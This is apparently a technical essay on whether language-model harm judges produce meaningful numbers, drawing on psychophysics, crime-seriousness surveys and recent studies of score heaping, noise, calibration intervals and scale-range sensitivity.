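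Plotting the survey's scores against dollars or deaths gives a curve, but the curve cannot by itself show that the intervals on the scale are unequal. If people feel that stealing $10,000 is only 1.6 times as serious as stealing $1,000, an accurate scale of felt seriousness has to flatten as the amount rises. The curve would count against the scale only if there were separate reasons to think that felt seriousness rises in proportion to the money.

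A 1982 study shows that judgments of crime seriousness can follow a curve or a straight line, depending on what they are plotted against. Participants judged the seriousness of 22 crimes and the severity of the punishments for them. Judged seriousness grew roughly as the square root of the prison term, so a crime with four times the sentence seemed about twice as serious. The judged severity of the punishments also grew as the square root of their length, so seriousness rises in a straight line when plotted against judged severity, even though it flattens when plotted against years in prison. The straight line doesn't prove that either set of judgments has equal intervals, because the way participants used numbers could have distorted both sets in the same way.

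The answer changes if the score is supposed to represent total damage. A measure of lives lost has to be proportional to the number of deaths, so twenty deaths must score twenty times as high as one. The bombing scores fail as such a measure, even if they accurately record what people feel. An evaluator who reports a flattening curve therefore has to say which construct the score is meant to measure. The survey's own construct clearly includes more than consequences. A parent who beats a young child to death scores 47.8, a man who stabs his wife to death scores 39.2, and a woman who stabs her husband to death scores 27.9, although one person dies in each case.

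### Problems with the crime scores

Some of the scores are out of order. A bomb that injures twenty people scores 30.5, but one that injures a single person scores 33.0, with no medical treatment needed in either case. Arson that causes $100,000 in damage scores 24.9, but arson that causes $500,000 in damage scores 22.3. The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggests that these reversals may have occurred because nobody saw all 204 crimes. A person who rated the bomb that injured twenty may never have seen the version that injured one, so the two scores can come from different people who use numbers differently. A judge that scores each response in a separate conversation has a similar problem, because it scores each one without access to the others.

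The amount stolen also has no consistent effect. Raising it from $10 to $1,000 adds 5.2 points to a theft from outside a building but only 0.3 points to a robbery at gunpoint in which nobody is hurt (9.4 against 9.7). The increase is neither a fixed number of points nor a fixed multiple of the score. Rescaling all the scores might make the effects of the amount stolen and the type of crime additive, but then it would be wrong to sum the published scores.

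Analysts must also decide how to average magnitude estimates. They usually take the geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ answers together and takes the $n$th root, because it treats "twice as serious" and "half as serious" as equal and opposite. But a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. If three people rate an offence 0, 10 and 40, replacing the zero with 1 gives a mean of 7.4, and replacing it with 0.1 gives 3.4. The first score is more than double the second, and the answers give no basis for choosing between them. Very high answers pose a similar problem, because magnitude estimation sets no upper limit. Collins (1988), in *Some Cautionary Notes on the Use of the Sellin-Wolfgang Index*, called for a standard treatment of zeros and of coding limits, and compared five kinds of average for 13 offences.

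In *Measuring Crime Seriousness*, Parton, Hansel and Stratton (1990) made the sharpest criticism of the national survey. They argued that some of its results are consistent with as many as a quarter of respondents not having made magnitude estimates at all. A respondent who ignores the instruction about ratios and gives marks from 1 to 100 fills in the form the same way as one who follows it. Laboratory studies of cross-modality matching accompanied the survey, but Parton and colleagues considered them irrelevant to whether the survey's own method had worked.

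They also held that most differences between groups of respondents have no clear interpretation, because the survey's version of magnitude estimation had everyone start from a bicycle theft worth 10. Victims of crime, for example, gave higher scores than other people, but they may find the other crimes more serious or bicycle theft less serious. Scores from language model judges have the same ambiguity. If two judges share an anchor text with a score of 0.5 and one gives higher scores to everything else, they may disagree about the anchor or about the rest.

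They also complained that the descriptions mention a person's status unsystematically. A teenage boy who beats his mother so badly that she needs hospital treatment scores 15.9, and one who does the same to his father scores 7.9. Many other descriptions just say "a person", so analysts cannot separate the effect of status from that of the act.

A simpler alternative is a category scale, on which people choose from a fixed set of grades. A judge's score from 1 to 5 uses a category scale, and a score from 0 to 1 is closer to this than to magnitude estimation because it is bounded at both ends. *Social Psychophysical Measurement* (1986) compared the two methods in two experiments with 292 university students, who rated the seriousness of crimes and the importance of values. Magnitude estimates were slightly less reliable and slightly worse at distinguishing between items. For values, the two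 kinds of scale also agreed less well than expected. These results give no reason to expect that letting a judge use any number would improve its harm scores. They also don't show that category scales have equal intervals, because a scale with unequal intervals can still give consistent answers.

### Do the numbers mean what they say?

Stevens's critics needed a way to test whether the ratios people report are really ratios. In 1996 Narens supplied two conditions that an experimenter can check. They are easiest to follow in a task that reverses magnitude estimation, in which the listener gets a number and adjusts a tone to match it.

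Commutativity means that the order of two adjustments doesn't affect the result. A listener makes a tone twice as loud as a reference and then makes another tone three times as loud as that one. On other trials, the listener triples the loudness first and then doubles it. If commutativity holds, both orders end at the same sound level.

Multiplicativity means that the numbers combine as they do in arithmetic. Doubling a sound's loudness and then tripling it should give the same level as making the original sound six times as loud in one step.

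To see what each condition establishes, write $\varphi(t)$ for the loudness of the reference tone $t$, and $\varphi(x)$ for the loudness of the tone $x$ that the listener produces when told to make it $p$ times as loud. Suppose that

$$\varphi(x) = f(p)\,\varphi(t)$$

where $f(p)$ is the factor that the listener actually applies on hearing the word for $p$. Commutativity then holds whatever the factors are, because $f(2) \times f(3)$ equals $f(3) \times f(2)$. Multiplicativity also needs $f(2) \times f(3) = f(6)$. A listener who multiplies loudness by 1.8 for "twice", by 2.5 for "three times" and by 3.5 for "six times" passes the first test, since both routes multiply loudness by 4.5. The same listener fails the second, since 4.5 is not 3.5. Narens proved that if commutativity holds, along with some technical conditions, the person is working with a ratio scale of sensation. Only if multiplicativity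 holds too can a researcher take the person's numbers at face value.

Two psychologists at the University of Regensburg ran the first test of this kind and published it in 2000. They and eight students adjusted half-second tones to be two, three, five, six or seven times as loud as a reference tone of 40 or 55 decibels. In other trials, they tripled the loudness of a tone they had earlier doubled, or doubled the loudness of one they had earlier tripled. Each person made every adjustment 15 times, and the researchers analysed each person and each reference level separately.

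Commutativity held in 17 of the 19 tests, but multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17. One typical listener reached 86.5 and 86.9 decibels by the two routes but stopped at 81.9 when asked for six times the loudness in one step. Across the seven listeners with the clearest data, the two-step adjustments ended about 5 decibels above the single step. This was even above the level the same listeners chose for seven times as loud, so the numbers did not preserve order. The researchers suspected that a small bias might be doubled when people make two adjustments in a row. To test this, they had two participants match the reference first and then make the match six times as loud. The result hardly differed from the single sixfold adjustment, so the number of steps was not the cause.

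People in this experiment evidently had a consistent sense of loudness ratios but did not apply the ratios they were naming. Researchers could in principle work out the function $f$ and correct for it, but later evidence suggests that no single correction would work. Ellermeier and colleagues had 20 people adjust a noise to be two, three or six times as intense as a light was bright, and adjust a light relative to a noise in the same way. Multiplicativity failed in 17 of 40 tests. The sixfold adjustment tended to come out too high, whereas in the loudness experiment it had come out too low. Commutativity failed in 7 of 40 tests, when chance alone would produce only about two failures at the usual 5% level. Ellermeier and colleagues still conclude that loudness and brightness may share a ratio scale.

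If a judge's numbers behaved similarly, "twice as harmful" might stand for some stable relation between two texts, but a score of 0.8 would still not represent twice the harm of 0.4. Testing for multiplicativity also misses some distortions. If $f(p)$ is a power of $p$, such as its square root, then $f(2) \times f(3)$ equals $f(6)$, so someone whose factors are all distorted in this way passes the test.

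### One comparison or two

The Regensburg listeners followed instructions to produce ratios, but other experiments suggest that people asked for ratios may judge differences instead. The problem dates to 1872, when the Belgian physicist Plateau described how eight artists had each painted a grey disc midway between a black one and a white one. As Narens recounts, the greys were almost identical even though the artists worked in different light. Plateau assumed that the artists had matched ratios, so that white was to grey as grey was to black, and he derived a power law from that. If he had assumed that they matched differences, he would have derived a logarithmic law from the same discs. In a footnote, he wrote only that ratios seemed to him the more rational assumption.

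Instructions should be able to separate judgments of differences from judgments of ratios. For example, the midpoint between 4 and 16 is 10 if the differences are equal, and 8 if the ratios are equal. In 1954 the psychologist W. R. Garner asked 18 people to set a tone between two others, once for equal differences in loudness and once for equal ratios. Thirteen of them chose the same setting both times. Warren Torgerson, another psychologist, proposed in 1961 that people perceive only one quantitative relation between two sensations, whether the experimenter asks about differences or ratios.

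Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum (1984), in *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness*, tested this more strictly. They hung eight weights, from 20 to 290 grams, out of sight under a table, and 24 people lifted them in every possible pair. Each person judged both the "difference" and the "ratio" of every pair. True differences and true ratios put pairs in different orders. For example, the difference between 6 and 4 is larger than that between 2 and 1, but the ratio is smaller. People who followed both instructions should therefore have produced two different orders.

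For 21 of the 24 people, the two orders were nearly the same. This fitted a theory in which people subtract one sensation from the other in both tasks, then convert the result into the kind of number they were told to give. One of the three exceptions volunteered his method. He had decided there were eight weights, numbered them 1 to 8, and calculated a difference or a ratio from those numbers. A language model could easily do the same, and its answers would then show that it can divide without showing that it perceives ratios of harm.

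How people converted their judgments into numbers depended heavily on the examples in the instructions. When the examples went up to "4 times as heavy", people on average called the heaviest weight 11 times as heavy as the lightest. When the examples went up to "32 times as heavy", another group's average was 25 times. Both groups ranked the pairs in much the same order. If harm judgments work like this, a rubric with extreme examples could widen the range of a judge's scores without changing which texts it rates as worse.

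An earlier experiment by other researchers, with the same set of weights, had instead found two separate orders. But it had given different groups of people different comparison weights, and Mellers and colleagues showed that such groups can use numbers so differently that their answers cross. The national crime survey has the same weakness, because it combined the answers of people who had rated different crimes.

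Birnbaum explains the single operation by arguing that ratios make no sense on a scale without a clear zero, such as degrees Celsius. Length does have a zero, and researchers have found different orders for the lengths of lines. Harm might resemble length, since a harmless text is a natural zero, but it might also resemble heaviness, which has a natural zero and still produced a single order. On the subtraction theory, magnitude estimates grow roughly exponentially with the felt difference. If three crimes are equally spaced in someone's mind and that person rates them 10, 20 and 40, the intervals between the ratings are unequal, but taking logarithms makes them equal.

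### Models that rate amounts of money

Researchers can test language models in the same way by giving them amounts that anyone can check. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). These ratings are of anticipated feelings about money, not of harm, and Marks and Vollberg do not take them as evidence that models feel anything.

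When each amount came in a separate prompt, every model's ratings flattened sharply. The nine models trained as assistants had fitted exponents from 0.01 to 0.37. The tenth, a base model without that training, came from an earlier dataset and had an exponent of about 0.07. A win of £12 is 60 times a win of £0.20, but its rating would be only about four and a half times as high with an exponent of 0.37, and 4% higher with an exponent of 0.01. Human choices between gambles imply a much straighter curve, with an exponent of about 0.88 in the standard estimate.

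The closed scale may explain part of this. Gemini 3 Flash used an average of 76% of the positive range for wins of up to £2, which left little room for larger wins. It rated wins of £6 or more at practically the maximum. A harm judge whose scale stops at 1 could run out of room in the same way if it gave high scores to minor harms.

When the models had to choose between a gamble and a sure sum, five of the nine took the gamble on at least 94% of the trials in which it was worth more on average. They could evidently tell the sums apart well enough to act on them, even though their ratings of those sums barely differed.

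The curve also depended on what else was in the model's context. Marks and Vollberg tested two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, in two further conditions. When the context included the model's own earlier ratings, the exponents rose from 0.16–0.20 to 0.34–0.56. When the model rated all the amounts in a single prompt, they reached 0.87–0.98, close to a straight line. The exponents rose in the same order in a second experiment, on percentage changes in share prices. Part of the effect could come from the format, because a model writing a numbered list may spread its answers over the range. But the curve also became straighter in the condition with earlier ratings, where the model still gave each answer separately.

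This change matters more than the curve itself to the question of equal intervals. Strong flattening is compatible with an interval scale of anticipated feeling, just as it is with one of felt seriousness. Two different curves for the same amounts are harder to reconcile with an interval scale. For wins of £1, £4 and £9, an exponent of 0.2 gives ratings proportional to 1, 1.32 and 1.55, so the first step is larger than the second. An exponent of 1 gives ratings proportional to 1, 4 and 9, so the second step is larger. If each win has one fixed value for the model, at least one set of ratings has unequal intervals. Otherwise, the value itself changes with the context, and the rating is no longer a property of the outcome alone.

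Harm judges usually see one response at a time, the condition that produced the flattest ratings of money. Evaluators could show a judge several responses together, but the score of each response might then depend on the others, and the judge would fail the earlier test with reference texts. It is unknown whether harm scores react as strongly as ratings of money. The evidence for the straightening comes from only two models, neither among the strongest of late 2026.

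### Compressed numbers inside models

The flattening might start with the way models represent numbers internally. For each token, a model computes long lists of values called hidden states, and researchers can measure the distance between the hidden states for two numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured these distances for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, mainly in two models of seven to eight billion parameters. In every layer of the main analysis, the distances fitted a logarithmic spacing, in which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200, better than an even one. Cacioli suggests that training text is enough to produce this spacing, because small numbers are much more common in it than large ones.

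A model may represent numbers on a compressed scale internally without giving compressed answers. Both models also had logarithmic spacing for durations and distances, yet they did no better than chance when asked which of two durations or distances was larger. Cacioli then altered the hidden states along the direction that encoded size. The change affected number comparisons mostly when made in early layers, although the logarithmic pattern was clearest in later ones.

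Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar gap. They asked seven small models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered 50% to 70% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier that read their hidden states got more than 90% right. The models made mistakes only when the two numbers were in different notations. GPT-4.1, a larger model, got 94% right on these mixed questions.

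These findings concern how a model reads a number such as "300 victims" and provide little evidence about how it chooses the digits of a harm score. The money experiment also suggests that any internal compression does not determine the shape of the answers, because the same two models gave ratings that rose almost linearly with the amounts once they saw all the amounts together.

### The missing experiment on harm

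A literature search found no study that plots a model's harm ratings against the number of victims or the size of a loss. The closest is *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which varies the harm of a wrongdoing across four levels: minor, moderate, major and critical. These levels are ordered but have no numerical values, so they can't be used to fit an exponent to the ratings.

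The experiment would not be hard to run. A judge could score an incident in which a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, and only the number of people who fall seriously ill would change, from 0 through 1, 10 and 100 to 10,000. The version with no victims matters because, as with the bomb that injures nobody, the judge may give the bad advice itself a substantial score. If $s$ is the score and $n$ the number of victims, the researchers could then fit

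$$s = b + kn^{\beta}$$

where $b$ is the score with no victims. They would also have to check that the largest incidents don't already score the maximum, because a ceiling flattens any curve. A second series could replace the victims with financial losses. Writing some of the numbers as words would show whether the notation affects the scores.

Researchers should show the judge each incident once in a separate prompt, once after its earlier scores and once in a list with all the others. If the exponent changed from 0.2 to 0.9 between these conditions, roughly as it did for money, an average harm score would depend on how the evaluator arranged the prompts. If it stayed at 0.2, the judge might represent harm on a stable, strongly curved scale. The researchers could then apply the earlier test of judged differences, for instance by asking the judge whether harm increases more from 1 victim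 to 10 than from 10 to 100.

Narens's two conditions also apply to the judge. A tester would tell the judge that 10 people fell ill and ask how many would make the incident twice as harmful. Suppose it answers 30, and then says that 150 victims would be three times as harmful as 30. Starting again from 10, it says that 50 would be three times as harmful, and that 150 would be twice as harmful as 50. Commutativity holds because both orders lead to 150. If the judge also says that 60 victims would be six times as harmful as 10, multiplicativity fails, because doubling and then tripling gave 150, and its "six times" cannot be taken literally.

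Starting from 10 victims, a judge that simply multiplies the number of victims would reach 60 whether it was asked to double and then triple the harm, triple and then double it, or multiply it by six in one step. It would pass both tests without assessing harm. Researchers could catch this by comparing its answers with the scores it gives the same incidents separately. If it answers that 20 victims are twice as harmful as 10 but scores the two incidents 0.82 and 0.80, either the multiplication or the scores misstate how much worse it considers the incident with 20 victims.

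## Which numbers judges use and how finely they distinguish

A judge that scores two incidents 0.82 and 0.80 seems to detect differences in harm as small as a fiftieth of its scale. People rarely use numbers that finely. Their survey answers cluster on a few favoured values, a pattern called heaping. Many censuses, for example, record too many ages ending in 0 or 5, and people who state a probability from 0 to 100 mostly pick multiples of 5 or 10. People can also give the same answer for different reasons, such as answering 50 because they believe the chances are even or because they have no idea.

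People also fit their ratings to the set of things they are rating. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci described this as a compromise between two rules, in what he called range-frequency theory. One rule places an item according to where it lies between the mildest and the most extreme item in the set. The other uses every part of the scale about equally often, so an item's rank matters too. The rating $J$ is a weighted average:

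$$J = wR + (1-w)F$$

Here $R$ is the item's position within the range, $F$ is the share of the other items that are milder, and $w$ is the weight of the range rule. Suppose someone rates four texts whose harm, on some underlying scale, is 0, 1, 2 and 10. The third text lies a fifth of the way up the range, so $R$ is 0.2, and two of the other three texts are milder, so $F$ is 2/3. With equal weights, its rating is 0.43. Adding two more texts with harms between 0 and 1 raises $F$ to 4/5 and the rating to 0.50, although the text and both ends of the range are unchanged.

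A judge that scores each text in a separate prompt cannot compare it with the other texts being scored, so it cannot spread its scores across them. Any information it has about how much texts vary in harm, and how often each level of harm occurs, has to come from the prompt or from training.

### Heaping in models' answers

The most detailed figures on heaping are for confidence scores, not harm scores. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100.

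| Model | Commonest value | Its share of answers | Share of the three commonest | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |

Between 89% and 97% of the answers are multiples of five, although these make up only about a fifth of the available numbers. The most common answers also differ between models, so a 90 from one model and a 95 from another may both be little more than defaults. Gemini was right on only 79% of the questions where it reported complete certainty.

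Some of the paper's statistics can't be right as printed. It reports an entropy (a measure of spread) of 0.95 bits for Gemini's answers, but any distribution with 68.4% of answers on one value and 92.1% on three has an entropy of at least 1.37 bits. The heaping is credible, because several other groups have found it with other models.

Dai and Wang looked for the source of this preference for round numbers in the token probabilities of two open-weight models, at the point where the models write the confidence value. Multiples of five held 92.4% of the probability on the five most likely tokens for Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B, so the preference exists before the software picks a token. Random sampling doesn't remove it. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Raising the temperature from 0 to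 1 lowered GPT-5.2's share of multiples of five only from 94% to 88%.

Dai and Wang think the cause is that round numbers are common in training text. The token probabilities fit this explanation, but they would look the same if models had learned that people round when unsure, or if a model had no finer judgment to express. The figure for Qwen is also hard to interpret, because Qwen models write 95 as a 9 followed by a 5, and the first digit doesn't show whether a number is a multiple of five.

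Models also heap their scores on a few values when they grade other texts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half points. All 15 of its scores on a cross-graded sample were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so a sensible rationale is not evidence that the score is finely graded. Heaping can also occur on unusual ranges. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a judge told to score from 6.2 to 7.2 gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases.

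Heaping exaggerates some differences in harm and hides others. Suppose a judge writes 0.7 for every text up to some level of harm and 0.8 for every text above it. Two texts just either side of that level get scores 0.1 apart even though they are almost equally harmful, and two texts at opposite ends of the 0.7 group get the same score despite differing in harm. Ordinary rounding has the same effect, but its boundaries are known, whereas nobody knows where a judge's boundaries lie or whether they are evenly spaced.

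### Good order, few levels

A judge that uses only a few different scores can still put cases in roughly the right order. For example, a judge might give every harmless text 0.2 and every harmful text 0.9. This separates the two groups, but no threshold on the scores could pick out the worst tenth for human review.

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, measured how well models' confidence scores rank cases and how many distinct thresholds they allow. Nine models answered yes-or-no questions from three datasets at temperature 0 and gave their confidence. The scores averaged 0.80 on a measure of ranking where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But across 25 combinations of model and dataset, an operator could set a confidence threshold at only 1 to 13 distinct levels. Part of the good ranking comes from the yes-or-no answers, which separate most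 of the cases even without the confidence values. Recalibration can't add the missing levels, because it gives cases with the same original score the same new score.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows how using few distinct values limits the choice of threshold. Qwen3-32B classified short texts by sentiment and used only eight confidence values, with more than half of its answers at exactly 95%. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of cases gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% required setting aside 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between. Averaging over the digits' token probabilities reduced that share to 28.1%. A developer who wants to send a fixed share of responses to human reviewers would face the same jumps with a harm judge whose scores cluster on a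 few values.

These models answered each question once, at temperature 0. When scores are sampled at a higher temperature, a judge can also give the same response different scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges of response quality on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Each judge scored every response ten times at temperature 0.7. The share of scores that matched the most common score for that response was 70–80% for the most consistent judges and only 40–50% for the least consistent.

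The scores also clustered near the top of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred responses often averaged above 8, but some judges gave even rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look good in isolation. Ties were common as a result. On the five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied 42.5% of them. InternLM2.5 20B tied 69%.

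### Harm ratings of stereotypes

The best evidence on harm itself comes from ratings of stereotypes. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write short stories and looked for characteristics that occurred together unusually often, such as being a woman and having an administrative job. They found 1,580 such associations. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom and the same 23 models then rated their agreement that each one reinforces a harmful stereotype, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Because the scale measures agreement, a 5 may reflect the rater's certainty as much as the severity of the harm.

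The average model rating correlated with the average human rating at 0.64, or 0.62 by rank. Individual models correlated less well with the panel, at 0.46 to 0.59. Models and people gave a 1 equally often, in about 14% of ratings, but people gave a 5 in 5.2% of ratings and models in only 1.7%. Models mostly gave 4s instead. Noise is unlikely to explain this difference. People disagreed with each other more than the models did, but noisier ratings should include more 1s as well as more 5s.

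Even a much higher correlation would not rule out a compressed scale. Suppose people rate five texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge rates them 2, 2.25, 2.5, 2.75 and 3. The correlation is a perfect 1, because the points lie exactly on a straight line, but the judge has squeezed four points of difference into one. The squeeze shows up in the slope of the regression line, which here is 0.25. In general

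$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{s_{\text{human}}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation and each $s$ is the standard deviation of that group's ratings, a measure of how widely they spread.

In *StereoTales*, the slopes ranged from 0.595 for GPT-4o to 1.041 for Qwen3.5 Plus, although the two models' correlations with the panel were almost identical (0.580 and 0.575). For an association that people rate 4 on average, the two regression lines predict nearly the same rating, 3.76 for GPT-4o and 3.78 for Qwen. For one that people rate 2, they predict 2.57 and 1.69. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen would therefore widen the gap between these two associations from 1.2 points to 2.1, a change that an evaluator could not detect from the correlations.

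A slope below 1 doesn't prove compression, however, because a weak correlation also lowers the slope. Dividing GPT-4o's slope by its correlation gives 1.03, so its ratings spread about as widely as the panel's averages. The models' average ratings spread more widely than the panel's, with a standard deviation of 0.76 compared with 0.59. The models did compress the top of the scale, where they give a 4 to some associations that people would rate 5. Ratings of quality and confidence show the opposite pattern and crowd near the top, while a harm judge in one published safety evaluation clusters its scores at both ends. A correction for one kind of rating may therefore make another kind worse.

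### The smallest difference that exceeds the noise

Repeat noise is the variation in a judge's scores when it rates the same text again under the same conditions. Its size is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of those repeated scores. If an evaluator averages $n$ readings of each of two texts, the smallest difference that stands out from the noise is roughly

$$d = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

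The 2 accounts for the noise in both averages, and the 1.96 sets $d$ so that the measured averages of two texts with the same long-run average would differ by more than $d$ only 5% of the time.

A judge whose scores cluster on multiples of 0.1 might give text P a 0.6 on one run in eight, a 0.7 on six and a 0.8 on one, and give text Q a 0.7 on half of its runs and a 0.8 on the other half. The long-run averages are 0.70 and 0.75, and $\sigma$ is 0.05 for both texts. With one reading of each, $d$ is 0.14, nearly three times the gap between the averages. The judge scores Q higher only half the time, ties the two texts 44% of the time and scores P higher 6% of the time.

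With eight readings of each text, $d$ falls to 0.049, just below the gap. The test is still weak, because the observed gap varies around the real one and will fall below $d$ about half the time. With 16 readings, $d$ is 0.035, and the evaluator will detect the difference about four times in five. Returns diminish because halving $d$ takes four times as many readings. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which repeated each judgment 50 times and combined the answers by majority vote, found little further gain beyond about 20 repetitions.

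Setting the temperature to 0 hides the noise without making the judge more precise. The judge would then score P 0.7 every time, and Q either always 0.7 or always 0.8, depending on which was slightly more probable. The gap between their scores would be 0 or 0.1, repeatable but wrong in both cases, and the evaluator would lose the only evidence that Q lies between 0.7 and 0.8.

Repeated judgments can also look consistent because the software is returning stored replies. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), 99.8% of the repeated judgments first collected were identical because the software that passed requests to the models was doing this. Anyone who missed it would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent. An evaluation that runs each judgment only once can't estimate how much the scores vary between repeats, and Anand's audit of 628 papers found that fewer than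 a quarter state whether they ran the evaluation more than once.

Anand uses the same kind of formula to compare whole systems, with an error term that also covers the choice of test questions and disagreement between judges. Nine judges scored the quality of responses from 0 to 5. With one judge and one run, the smallest detectable difference between two systems ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the set of questions. The median improvement Anand recovered from published papers was 0.28 points. The panel included one deliberately weak judge and one outdated one, which probably raised these minimums. Even the lowest, 0.41, equals 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so if harm judges are similar, a difference of 0.05 between two chatbots' mean scores would often be too small to distinguish from error.

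Averaging over many texts reduces the noise between repeated runs, but the gaps between models on leaderboards are often very small. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini judge 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, easily narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones. But that is about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, and *MÖVE* recommends treating the ranking as a set of broad tiers.

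### What averaging leaves behind

Repeating a judgment removes only the part of the error that changes from run to run. For an average score $\bar{s}$,

$$\bar{s} = h + b + \bar{e}$$

where $h$ is the score the text should get, $b$ is the error that recurs on every run, and $\bar{e}$ is the average noise. More readings shrink $\bar{e}$ towards zero and leave $b$ untouched. A judge that always rates medical advice 0.1 too high will do so in the average of a thousand runs.

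Heaping is mostly part of $b$. Averaging separated P from Q only because the judge's choice between 0.7 and 0.8 shifted with the text. If the judge had given both texts 0.7 on every run, more repeats would not have separated them. Even when averaging does separate texts, an average of 0.75 need not represent an amount of harm halfway between 0.7 and 0.8. The averages will also heap if the judge switches abruptly from one favoured number to the next.

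In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges score 2,377 student essays at least three times each. One or two readings were enough to get consistent scores from a judge, but averaging more readings did not make the scores as accurate as those of a second trained human marker. Sunkavalli concludes that repetition makes a score more precise without removing its bias. The variation between repeats came largely from the sampling temperature, which was 0.7.

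### Intervals for a single score

An evaluator needs human ratings to know how far a judge's score may be from what people would say. Conformal prediction uses those ratings to put an interval around each score. In the simplest version, the evaluator collects judge scores and human ratings for a set of calibration texts and sorts the absolute differences between them. With 99 texts and a target of 90%, the 90th smallest difference is the margin. If the margin is 0.15, a new text with a score of 0.70 gets an interval from 0.55 to 0.85. At least 90% of intervals made this way will contain the human rating.

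That guarantee holds on average over many texts, and only if the new texts are like the calibration texts. A margin calculated from everyday conversations can't be relied on for jailbreak attempts.

In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine more elaborate versions, whose intervals can vary in width from text to text. The judges rated summaries and chains of reasoning from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one of the better methods gave intervals averaging 0.69 points wide for a summary's factual consistency and 2.62 points wide for its coherence, both with coverage close to the 90% target. On one set of reasoning problems, another method reached its target only with intervals 3.82 points wide, nearly the full 4 points between the ends of the scale, so the score barely narrowed the range of plausible ratings.

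A narrow interval doesn't mean the judge's own number was accurate. GPT-4o mini's ratings of fluency were off by 1.98 points on average. Repeating the ratings would not have reduced this error, because it recurred each time. The midpoints of the intervals were off by only 0.49, because the method had learned from the human ratings how to correct the judge.

The caution about scale types also applies to these intervals. Saying that people would probably rate a text between 2 and 4 uses only the order of the grades, but comparing the widths of two intervals at different places on the scale assumes that the grades are equally spaced.

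Human ratings of harm are themselves uncertain. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts designed to have harm levels between 0.4 and 0.8. If people disagree about responses in the same way, an interval meant to cover one person's rating would have to be widest in the range that includes a threshold such as 0.7.

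## Experiments that change only the scale

People's disagreement about harm limits any check of a judge against human ratings, but changing the range of the scale tests a judge against itself. If nothing else in the prompt changes, a text that gets 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 should get 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 and 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. To compare the answers, researchers convert each score $x$ on a range from $a$ to $b$ into its position within the range:

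$$z = \frac{x-a}{b-a}$$

The 5.2 becomes 4.2/6, which is 0.7 again.

Rounding makes small mismatches unavoidable. On a whole-number scale from 0 to 5, rounding can move a score by up to a tenth of the range. Scores also vary when the same text is scored again, so a careful experiment would also score the texts twice on the same range and count how many scores change.

Comparing positions is stricter than checking for equal steps, because the two ends must also stand for the same amounts of harm in every format. Suppose three texts score 0, 0.5 and 1 on one range and 0, 0.4 and 0.8 on another. The steps are still equal, but the top of the second range stands for more harm. A text at 0.8 on the first range would therefore score 0.64 on the second, below a threshold of 0.7.

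### One judge on thirteen ranges

The widest set of ranges comes from an experiment on the quality and correctness of answers, not on harm. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini respond to 2,284 tasks from six benchmarks and then score its own responses on thirteen ranges. The prompt asked for one number between the minimum and the maximum and did not describe what any number meant. Averaged over the twelve other ranges, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100 relative to a scale from 0 to 5, and 5.7% moved by more than 20. The published counts give these shares for six of the ranges:

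| Range | Moved by more than 10 points | Moved by more than 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% | 4.3% |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% | 4.9% |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% | 7.5% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% | 6.5% |

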